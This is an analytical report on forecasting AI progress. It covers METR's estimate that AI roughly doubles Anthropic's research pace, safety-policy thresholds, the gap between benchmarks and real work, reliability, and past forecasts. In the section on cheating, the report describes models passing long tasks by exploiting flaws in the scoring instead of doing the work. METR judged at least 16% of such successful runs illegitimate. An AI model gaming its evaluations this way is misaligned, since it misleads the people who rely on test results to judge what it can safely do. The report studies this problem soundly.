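The part that people can examine is less stable than the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 suggests. Bot Mutiny reports that other analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included all developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR thinks the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

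Estimates of the acceleration also depend heavily on the newest models. In the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 (a developer's description of a model's abilities and risks), Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7. METR's 1.9 is higher because it includes models that were not yet public. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace, but he thinks this explanation no longer works once the internal models are included.

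METR gives two more reasons why it may be overstating the acceleration. The first is that AECI consists of tasks whose answers are easy to verify, which are also the easiest tasks to train on. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam presents figures from work inside OpenAI and Google that suggest AI is improving more slowly on real research tasks. METR's second reason is that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case some of the doubling is a return to normal.

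The low baseline matters most when extending the trend of the whole field. The leading model at any time sets that trend, whichever company built it, so a company that starts behind can improve at twice the usual pace without changing the trend until it overtakes the others. This may partly explain why Epoch's index, which uses public models, still looked like a straight line in November.

There are also reasons why METR may be understating the change. Some growth rates had risen again shortly before the assessment, AI was taking over more research tasks, and AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

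### Anthropic's changing estimate

Anthropic has a practical reason to measure this, because its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much, and automation plausibly explains the increase.

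In February 2026 Anthropic judged the risks from automated research to be low. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument in May and found that it did not adequately support that conclusion. The survey of Anthropic's staff was small, asked coarse questions and gave little evidence about the level of risk. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before it could do all of the research itself.

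Anthropic published its next risk report in August. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI in the public version but put it below a factor of two. In the private version, which METR also saw, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company said it could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the danger from the mid-July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

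The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and Anthropic still found no sustained doubling. Six weeks later, METR estimated a speed-up of about two times. The figures are compatible, since "at least 1.5" allows for two and METR had newer models to study. The baselines also differ. METR compares progress with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy compares it with the fastest sustained rate. If that rate was higher than the average, the same progress today is a smaller multiple of it.

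Within days of METR's assessment, Anthropic changed its position. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change through the company's filings for its stock market listing. In an earlier filing, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it stated in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, but called that conclusion uncertain. On 10 November, it announced in a new filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. Anthropic had therefore extrapolated a trend and acted on the result as its best guess.

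Anthropic has also started to deliberately slow the feedback loop in AI development. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post about an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reports two measures from 30 November. Anthropic moved the start of its next large training run from November to January, and it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable. Nobody outside the company can verify either measure, a problem the post also raises.

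The 14-day wait will have little effect even if Anthropic keeps to it. If the boost that researchers get from AI doubles every four months, using models two weeks older lowers that boost by about 8%. If labour accounts for half of research output and experiments for the other half, output falls by about 4%.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. The day after the assessment was published, she argued that doubling overall progress requires a much larger boost to researchers.

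Cotra first separates algorithms from compute. Growth in training compute has not sped up, so algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress. She estimates that they must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. In the earlier breakdown of effective compute, algorithms supplied 40% of growth and compute 60%. If growth doubles from 100 to 200 and compute still supplies 60, algorithms have to supply 140 instead of 40, which is 3.5 times as much.

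Her second step separates the contribution of labour from that of experiment compute. She uses a simple economic model, Cobb-Douglas, in which research output is the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of experiment compute. If compute stays the same, a 2 to 3 times increase in output implies a 4 to 9 times increase in labour. The table repeats her calculation with the 40% share, for METR's best guess and for the two other values that would not surprise METR.

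| Overall progress compared with the old rate | Growth of algorithms | Boost to labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.75 times | 3 times |
| 2 times | 3.5 times | 12 times |
| 3 times | 6 times | 36 times |

These are boosts to speed. Cotra compares a tenfold boost to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for every day that passes outside. Having ten times as many researchers would achieve far less, because they would get in each other's way.

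Her third step allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. She estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that after several months of faster progress, the boost needed today is about tenfold.

In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months before. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers these answers very weak evidence. People gave them with little thought, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

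Better measurements are scarce. METR's own experiments compare how long software developers take with and without AI. In February, METR (2026) explained that these had become unreliable because more and more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those who still took part probably gain the least from AI.

Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that if each line is as good and as concise as before, every standard economic model implies that coding agents alone make researchers more than twice as productive. For example, if research output rises with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times as much code doubles output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa, and his condition is demanding, since AI may write longer code. His result is also far below a tenfold increase,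 so it supports a substantial boost but not one as large as Cotra's.

### What it takes to hold the new pace

Cotra's third step can be turned into a rough test of whether the acceleration will last. Before AI helped much, research staff grew about 1.6-fold a year, judging by OpenAI's figure, and compute grew about fivefold. In her model, research output therefore grew by the square root of 1.6 × 5, or about 2.8-fold a year. Algorithms improved at a steady pace over that period, so each year of progress must have made ideas about 2.8 times harder to find.

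If algorithms now make 2.5 years of progress in one year, ideas become about 13 times (2.8^2.5) harder to find each year. Staff and compute supply only a factor of 2.8, so AI has to supply the remaining factor of almost 5. Because labour enters the calculation as a square root, AI's boost to labour has to grow about 23-fold a year.

The staff polls suggest slower growth. If the reported boost doubles every four months, it grows eightfold a year, enough for algorithms to improve at twice the old pace but not at 2.5 times. Overall progress would then settle at 1.4 times the old rate if algorithms account for 40% of progress, as in the earlier breakdown, or 1.7 times if they account for two thirds, as Cotra's figure of 2.5 implies. The polls are weak, so this is only rough evidence that even a steeper straight line depends on AI helping much more next year than it does now.

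For the rate to keep rising, AI's help would have to grow faster still. Cotra considers that a reasonable default expectation. She writes in her post's subtitle that if acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". Superintelligence here means AI far beyond the best humans. Mowshowitz likewise thinks that, on a naive extrapolation, AI may be less than a year from improving itself without people, but he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

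METR estimates that algorithms are improving at 2.5 to 3.5 times their old pace. If that pace has leveled off, f is 60% to 71% of β, which is below the threshold at which the feedback sustains itself. But the acceleration is only a year old, and if the pace is still rising, the feedback could already be stronger than this.

### Forecasts after METR's assessment

Several forecasters had expected less. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who advised Cotra on her modelling, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Mowshowitz puts the new finding several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Cotra thinks a naive reading of it implies much shorter timelines than most outside researchers, including the AI Futures Project, have projected.

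Mowshowitz also quotes a projection by Todd from Anthropic's data on how much of its research Claude leads. If that trend continues, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The data cover only a few months, which is weak support for the projection, and the last tasks that still need people may be the hardest to automate.

None of these revisions makes compounding acceleration a central forecast. For superintelligence to arrive within a year, the doubling has to be real, feedback has to pass its threshold soon, and no bottleneck can stop the acceleration. A forecaster who gives each condition a 70% chance, assuming the previous ones hold, gives all three together a 34% chance. Her chance of superintelligence within a year is lower still, because the curve might take longer than that even if all three hold. The projection is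 well above her median, but it is a 90% upper bound only if she gives progress at least that fast a 10% chance or less.

A steady doubled rate is a better candidate for a central forecast of Anthropic's progress over the next year. Progress could be faster if gains compound, or slower if the baseline was low, the gains are concentrated in easily checked tasks, or new ideas become harder to find. The old rate is no longer a credible ceiling for Anthropic, since even a 1.3-times speedup would exceed it. The case is weaker for the field as a whole, because METR studied only one company and the trend in the public index has not changed.

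Forecasts for the 2030s have to weigh feedback against slower growth in compute. Suppose compute grows at half its old rate, which also slows experiments, while staff growth and the strength of feedback stay the same. Without feedback, progress falls to 55% of its old rate. If feedback is as strong as a speed-up of 1.3 times implies, progress runs at about 73% of the old rate. This rises to 116% for a speed-up of 2 times, which is METR's best guess, and 177% for a speed-up of 3 times. So even if growth in compute is certain to slow, the old trend is not an upper bound for 2035, because progress would be slightly faster than the trend under METR's best guess.

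## Whether test results carry over to real work

Most of the evidence behind these trend lines, including much of METR's evidence on Anthropic, comes from tasks whose answers are easy to check. A projection can therefore predict test results correctly but overestimate how well AI will do real work. When METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it noted that AI agents still could not reliably do fairly low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance, and that the link between the trend and real-world impact was unclear.

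### A delay or a slower rate

If AI does worse at real work than on tests, the effect on a forecast depends on whether the gap stays the same or grows. Suppose AI has a horizon of 40 hours on a test and 1.25 hours on real work, and the test horizon doubles every four months. If the work horizon also doubles every four months, AI reaches each milestone at work 20 months after it does on the test, because going from 1.25 to 40 hours takes five doublings. If the work horizon doubles only every eight months, the delay keeps growing.

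| Task length | On the test | At work, constant gap | At work, widening gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | Now | In 20 months | In 40 months |
| Working month (167 hours) | In 8 months | In 28 months | In 56 months |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | In 23 months | In 43 months | In 85 months |

A forecaster can correct for a constant gap between test results and real work by moving the whole trend line to a later date. If the gap is widening, she needs a different growth rate, which she can't get from the test. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a forum post, argues that benchmark scores reliably show which of two models is better but not how much better. A small increase in score could mean a large increase in ability, or the reverse.

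The gap could widen because developers train their models on tasks like those in the tests. *How to game the METR plot*, another forum post, raises this concern about METR's software tasks. If the training helps less with other kinds of work, the test trend will overstate progress there. The post goes too far in also claiming that METR's straight line follows almost automatically from its logistic fit, because a model that solved no more tasks than its predecessor would not get a longer horizon from any such fit.

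### Inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies have recently begun to publish how often agents succeed at their own researchers' tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. In a November update, OpenAI reported that unaided success rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

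In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compared such data with forecasts in November. He estimated the length of tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. His estimate for OpenAI was 16 minutes, after an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. For Google DeepMind, which published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model, it was about nine minutes. Horizons estimated from the models' ECI scores were much longer, at roughly nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long) and six hours for Google (41 times as long). The original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

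Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew "dramatically more slowly" from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart predicted. He concludes that the gap is large and widening.

The size of the gap depends partly on whose working time is used to measure tasks. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that a specialist in the field may be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own specialists, a 33-fold gap could shrink to about threefold. Naam's test horizons are also estimates. He applies a rule of thumb, that every five-point gain in ECI doubles the 80% horizon, to models stronger than those METR could measure well.

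Even if the whole 33-fold gap is real, it is only five doublings. At 14 ECI points a year, Naam's rule implies a doubling every 4.3 months, so a constant gap would delay each milestone by about 22 months. Naam also makes the stronger claim that the gap is widening.

One can roughly check that claim with OpenAI's headline figures by placing the two groups of tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their midpoints on a logarithmic scale, and drawing a success curve like METR's through the two points.

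| Horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, fairly close to METR's recent pace, while the 80% horizon barely grew. So the data support Naam's claim at 80% success but give it little support at 50%. The 80% figures are also much less certain, because they lie far below the two-hour tasks where the curve starts. Even if rounding the success rates to whole percentages were the only source of error, the 80% horizon could be anywhere from 9 to 17 minutes in March and from 12 to 21 minutes in October, so it may have more than doubled or even shrunk.

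OpenAI cautions that part of the rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Success rises if researchers learn which requests are hopeless and stop making them, and falls if they start delegating harder tasks of the same length. Google's chart covers a single period, so it can't show growth. The companies' data are therefore good evidence that a gap exists, but weak evidence that it is widening.

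A single time horizon for "AI research" also averages over kinds of work with very different success rates. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates for August to October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

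### Tidy tasks and messy ones

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks are easier than real ones. A computer can score every task, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be. None of them involve other agents, few involve scarce resources, and very few penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Lee adds that real workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and people, and that a task's goals may change along the way.

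Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much this matters by scoring their longer tasks for "messiness", a count of 16 features that make work harder for AI, such as irreversible mistakes and limited resources. Models did worse on messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones, which suggests a constant gap. However, a computer could score even the messiest of these tasks, so the result may not extend to work whose quality is a matter of opinion.

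In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR added more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, where answers can be checked, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles every 3.6 months.

Models did much worse on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America describes one test in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning may explain the difference, since it works best when a computer can check the answer and is hard to apply to decisions such as which research direction to choose.

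A success rate of zero shows that AI can't yet do a task, but gives no growth rate to extrapolate. The models may get better at designing evaluations as quickly as they did at coding, or they may not improve for years. A forecaster who expects AI to take over all of AI research needs some view on how quickly they will improve, and can't get one from METR's software trend.

Even code that passes its tests may not be good enough to use. SWE-bench is a benchmark in which models fix real problems in open-source software and automated tests check the fixes. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short online summary, reports that human maintainers rejected half of the passing solutions for poor code quality or broken project conventions. Maintainers also reject some code written by people, so some of these rejections may have nothing to do with AI.

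The effect on a projection depends on how the rejection rate changes as models improve. Suppose a model's pass rate rises from 60% to 90%. If maintainers keep rejecting half of the passing solutions, the share they accept rises only from 30% to 45%, and it can never exceed 50%. But if better models also write cleaner code and maintainers accept 80% of what passes, the accepted share rises from 30% to 72%, a larger gain than the rise in the pass rate.

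METR has also compared AI with people on a real, open-ended project. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which AI and people achieve the same improvement. AI is cheaper only below that budget. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. By METR's very uncertain estimate, people spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, mostly on ideas that failed. Six AI models, each allowed up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The best, Opus 4.8, improved the speed by about 1.5%.

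These agents started from an already highly optimised program, so further gains were hard to find. Still, the result fits OpenAI's figures, because AI is useful for small pieces of research but falls behind as the work gets larger.

### Steep and flat success curves

How much a longer horizon helps at work depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In the July version of the worker survey, Mertens and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.27. On METR's tasks, the same increase lowers them by 1.08, four times as much.

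If AI succeeds half the time at a certain task and its horizon then grows tenfold, its success rate at that task rises to 75% with METR's slope, but to only 57% with the slope from the workers' ratings.

Horizons also grow at different speeds in the two studies, doubling every 2.7 months in the July version of the survey and every 3.6 months in METR's latest report. Given these rates and the slopes, the log-odds of success at a fixed task length rise by about 0.36 a year in the survey and 1.08 a year on METR's tasks.

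| Years from the start | Success on a software task (METR's slope) | Success on a text-based work task (survey's slope) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 59% |
| 2 | 90% | 67% |
| 3 | 96% | 75% |

Three years of progress on the text-based tasks thus raise the success rate as much as one year on the software tasks, although the horizon grows faster in the survey. Anyone who applies METR's horizon growth to office work and assumes that success will jump as it does in software will expect far too much too soon. But because success falls only slowly as text-based tasks get longer, AI helps with long ones well before its horizon reaches them.

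Neither slope fits every kind of work. In about half of the job families in the survey, a tenfold increase in task length lowers the log-odds of success by between 0.14 and 0.39, and in the rest the effect is too small to distinguish from zero. Success rates range from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the survey covers only tasks that a language model could help with. OpenAI's research tasks look more like METR's. When the length of OpenAI's tasks doubled in October, success fell from 46% to 35%, a drop in log-odds of about 1.5 for a tenfold increase. The flat curve may therefore suit self-contained writing, and the steep one may suit projects in which later steps depend on earlier ones.

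Newer models improved about equally at every task length, but larger models in the survey beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks. If developers come to rely more on size for progress, performance on long tasks may improve less than the past trend suggests.

### Half the time, or nineteen times in twenty

Few employers would accept a worker who fails at half of their tasks. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a chart based on 50% success "does not address reliable performance". Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

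Metavert's online reference page, *METR Benchmarking*, cites METR's summary that the best public models in early 2026 had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success and 1.5 hours at 80%. METR's success curve can extend these figures to higher success rates. The last column assumes that horizons double every four months.

| Required success rate | Horizon | Delay compared with 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | None |
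| 80% | 1.5 hours | 12 months |
| 95% | 9 minutes | 25 months |
| 99% | 44 seconds | 40 months |

METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% reliability, so the gap between them looks constant. If the gap also stays constant at higher standards, requiring 95% reliability delays the forecast by about two years but doesn't slow the trend. Marcus is right that no one has shown that it does. The bottom two rows of the table depend entirely on the shape of the fitted curve, and strong models still fail the occasional task that takes a person only a few minutes. Judging by OpenAI's figures, the 80% horizon may grow more slowly than the 50% horizon on real research tasks.

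Reliability also means getting the same task right every time. ShellBench, a benchmark released in November 2026, tests agents three times on each of a set of everyday tasks, such as handling emails, calendars and receipts. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, the top scorer, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. An agent with an independent 75% chance of success in each run would succeed in all three only 42% of the time.

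### Cheating and the shortage of long tasks

As models improve, test results become less reliable even as a measure of performance on the test. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the tasks behind its original horizons took people eight hours or less. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) adds that the human times for METR's longest tasks are more often guessed than measured. A model that solves nearly everything in the test could have a horizon slightly longer than the longest tasks or much longer.

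Longer tasks help, but they take a lot of work to make. Timing one person on each of 100 week-long tasks would take 4,000 hours, more than the 2,529 hours people spent on all the tasks in METR's original study. Much longer tasks would also be hard to score automatically without making them unrealistically tidy.

Models also sometimes pass by cheating, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Metavert reports that METR reviewed successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. If the measured success rate is 50%, removing 16% of the successes lowers it to 42%. Given the eightfold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons, this drop shortens the 50% horizon by more than a third.

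METR's estimate of the 50% horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depends on how it scores the runs in which the model cheated. The estimate is 11 hours if those runs count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes, while a third scoring method gives 71 hours. The highest estimate is about 25 times the lowest. That is more than four and a half doublings, or about 18 months of progress if horizons double every four months.

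If all models cheated at the same rate, every measured horizon would be too long, but the trend would not change. If newer models cheat more, the trend line is too steep. For others to be able to check her upper bound, a forecaster has to state how she counts cheating, because the same model could be below the bound under one method and far above it under another.

### How tests can understate ability

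Tests can also make AI look weaker than it is, because outside evaluators usually test public models while the companies have better ones. In its report on early 2026, METR judged that the companies' best internal models probably had time horizons of at least 16 hours at 50% success and three to four hours at 80%. Public models had a horizon of 1.5 hours at 80%, so the internal models would be four to six months ahead if horizons double every four months.

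Companies can also use far more computation on a task than most tests allow. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who estimates the difference at roughly 10,000-fold. Results also depend on the software around a model. In ShellBench, Meta's Muse Wonder Full succeeded 56% of the time with one set of tools and 38% with another, so a single test can easily understate what a model could do with better tools.

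These arguments explain less of the gap Naam found. OpenAI's researchers have access to internal models, and in October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. They therefore don't face most of the limits of an outside test, yet their success rates are low.

Those rates understate how useful the agents are, because they count only work done without help. In OpenAI's September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An agent can still save a researcher an afternoon even if it needs correcting twice. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers in an internal poll would rather work with OpenAI's latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. But the researchers also complained that agents lack research taste and produce low-quality work that they have to review closely.

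All of this can make a forecast of AI's level too low. It makes the forecast growth rate too low only if the hidden advantage is increasing, for example because companies keep their best models internal for longer than they used to.

### Capability and adoption

Companies may not let an AI system do a task even if it can. The Faster, Please! article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a new record on METR's chart won't by itself persuade American companies to hand over control.

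One reason for caution is that checking the AI's work takes time. Suppose a task takes a worker 90 minutes, and she checks the AI's answer and redoes the task herself if it is wrong.

| Time to check an answer | Average time per task at 70% success | Average time per task at 93% success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 42 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 87 minutes | 66 minutes |

If checking the AI's output takes 15 minutes, AI already halves the work with a 70% success rate. If checking takes an hour, AI saves almost nothing at 70% and only about a quarter of the time at 93%. A firm in the second case could reasonably wait years to adopt AI, although the AI is equally capable in both cases.

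The harm from serious mistakes can also outweigh the time saved. Agents broke at least one safety requirement in 15.7% of all ShellBench attempts, and in one task they recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments 40% of the time. A firm has to consider how much harm such errors do as well as how often they occur.

Firms can use AI for work it does badly, but they can't profitably hand over much work that it is unable to do, so adoption usually lags behind capability. A forecaster who treats a capability trend as her central forecast can reasonably treat the same trend as an upper bound on how much work firms will have handed over to AI by a given date. She first has to correct for the difference between tests and work, because test results can overstate or understate what AI can do in real work.

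## How earlier extrapolations of AI progress turned out

Several forecasts that extended AI trends have now reached their target dates. AI progress mostly exceeded straight extensions of past trends but fell short of forecasts that assumed acceleration. But there are few of these forecasts, and most cover the same two years.

### Scoring a median and a bound

If a forecaster is well calibrated, about half of outcomes land above her medians and about one in ten land above her 90% upper bounds. Counting how often AI progress ended up above earlier trend lines can therefore test whether such lines are better read as central forecasts or as upper bounds.

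A small set of forecasts can be enough to tell medians from upper bounds. Out of ten independent outcomes, at least four would exceed their forecasts 83% of the time if the forecasts were medians, but only about 1% of the time if they were 90% upper bounds. Showing that a set of medians is slightly too low is much harder, because even with perfect medians, seven or more of the ten outcomes would exceed them 17% of the time.

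### METR's line after one year

METR published its seven-month doubling time in March 2025, shortly after Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives that model a horizon of 60 minutes. The table extends this horizon at the rate Kwa and colleagues report, one doubling every 207 days, and compares the results with the horizons of later models. The predictions are this report's calculations, not METR's.

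| Model | Release | Line from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Measured horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 71 minutes | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 104 minutes | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 minutes | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 191 minutes | 719 minutes | 300 to 3,960 |

By February 2026 the extrapolated trend line had reached 3.2 hours, while Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours. Even the fastest rate in METR's 95% interval, a doubling every 166 days, gives 4.2 hours. The line is below the whole interval around each of the four models' measurements.

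These figures are uncertain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's interval runs from 32 to 106 minutes, so the trend line could have been anywhere from 1.7 to 5.6 hours in February 2026. The interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5 hours, which falls within that range. Lee quotes David Rein of METR on the Opus 4.6 result: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

METR also changed its method between the January figures and the one for Opus 4.6. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) describes this March correction. Without it, Opus 4.6's measured time horizon might have been as much as 15 hours, so the correction makes the overshoot look smaller.

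The new tasks introduced in January had the opposite effect. On METR's original tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes, which puts the line at 140 minutes for Opus 4.5. Its measured horizon was 289 minutes, with an interval from 110 to 1,268. Opus 4.5, o3 and GPT-5 were still above the line, but the line was inside all three intervals.

METR's trend line was too low for its first year, though nobody can say precisely by how much. The size of the error also depends on the measure. Marcus, citing a chart by Naam, points out that Claude Mythos was not far off trend on Epoch's broader capability index.

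### A line fitted just before reasoning models

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method behind that index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, defined so that a model scores 50% when the two are equal. They then asked what a forecaster would have predicted in September 2024 by extending a straight line through the leading models' capabilities.

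The line was slightly too low for the following year. All the models that raised the record after that were reasoning models, such as o1 and o3. Ho and colleagues had deliberately picked a starting date just before reasoning models appeared, a choice they call "in some sense maximally pessimistic". The test therefore shows how a trend break can affect a forecast, but not how often such breaks occur.

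With hindsight, Ho and colleagues place the break in April 2024, with capabilities growing 1.95 times as fast afterwards. But when they ran their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average.

### Benchmark forecasts for the end of 2025

Researchers were forecasting benchmark scores before AI agents became common. In July 2022, Steinhardt and colleagues tried to predict how the best models would score on MATH and MMLU, tests of mathematics and general knowledge. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to agents.

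The researchers used a straight-line trend over release dates to predict the leading models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers. They then used an S-curve to convert the ratings into benchmark scores. When they tested this method on 38 older models, the typical error for leading models was 9.5 percentage points, but some of the test periods lasted only two months.

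At about the same time, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast benchmark scores for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their answers with the outcomes. The same outcomes can also be used to score the two-step method, whose forecasts were for January 2026.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Two-step method | Survey median | Outcome |
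|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | – | 40% | 40.7% |

The two-step method's forecasts were too high for SWE-bench Verified and too low for Cybench and RE-Bench. In log-odds, the forecast was 0.46 too high on SWE-bench Verified and 0.85 too low on Cybench. There was reason to expect the RE-Bench forecast to be low, because it used scores from agents that nobody had spent much effort improving. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of problems with the researchers' simple tools but 62% with the best public ones. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too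 conservative, both because little effort had gone into improving the agents and because the forecasts left out the new reasoning methods.

They also gave a best guess of December 2026 for when AI would match the RE-Bench experts, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. AI matched the experts about a year before the best guess. That date was inside the interval, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the interval covered almost eight years.

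Four of the five survey medians were too low, but on RE-Bench and FrontierMath the difference was tiny. Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. About 80% of these ranges across the five benchmarks did contain it, so they were well calibrated overall. Many of the respondents who explained their forecasts extrapolated existing trends. On Cybench, the median was 20 points too low, which Epoch AI thinks was partly because people relied on a sense that the test was hard instead of extrapolating.

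The forecasters did much worse on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. But forecasters typically assumed that revenue would grow two- to threefold in a year, which gives at most $19.2 billion even from the correct figure of $6.4 billion. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold. Only 58% of the forecasters' 80% ranges contained the outcome.

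Half of these forecasters expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, yet they predicted barely half of the actual revenue. But they overestimated the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem, predicting 2% when the figure was about 0.6%. So their optimism about AI did not push all their forecasts in the same direction.

### Biological Anchors

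The longest test comes from *Biological Anchors*, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra. She estimated how much computation it would take to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Her estimate was a weighted average of five guesses, some based on the computing capacity of the human brain. She then extended trends in spending, chip prices and algorithms to find when developers could afford that much computation. Her median estimate was in the 2050s.

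According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's forecast was close on spending and chip prices, but she expected algorithms to become only about 30% more efficient a year. The measured increase is 200% a year, which means efficiency triples annually.

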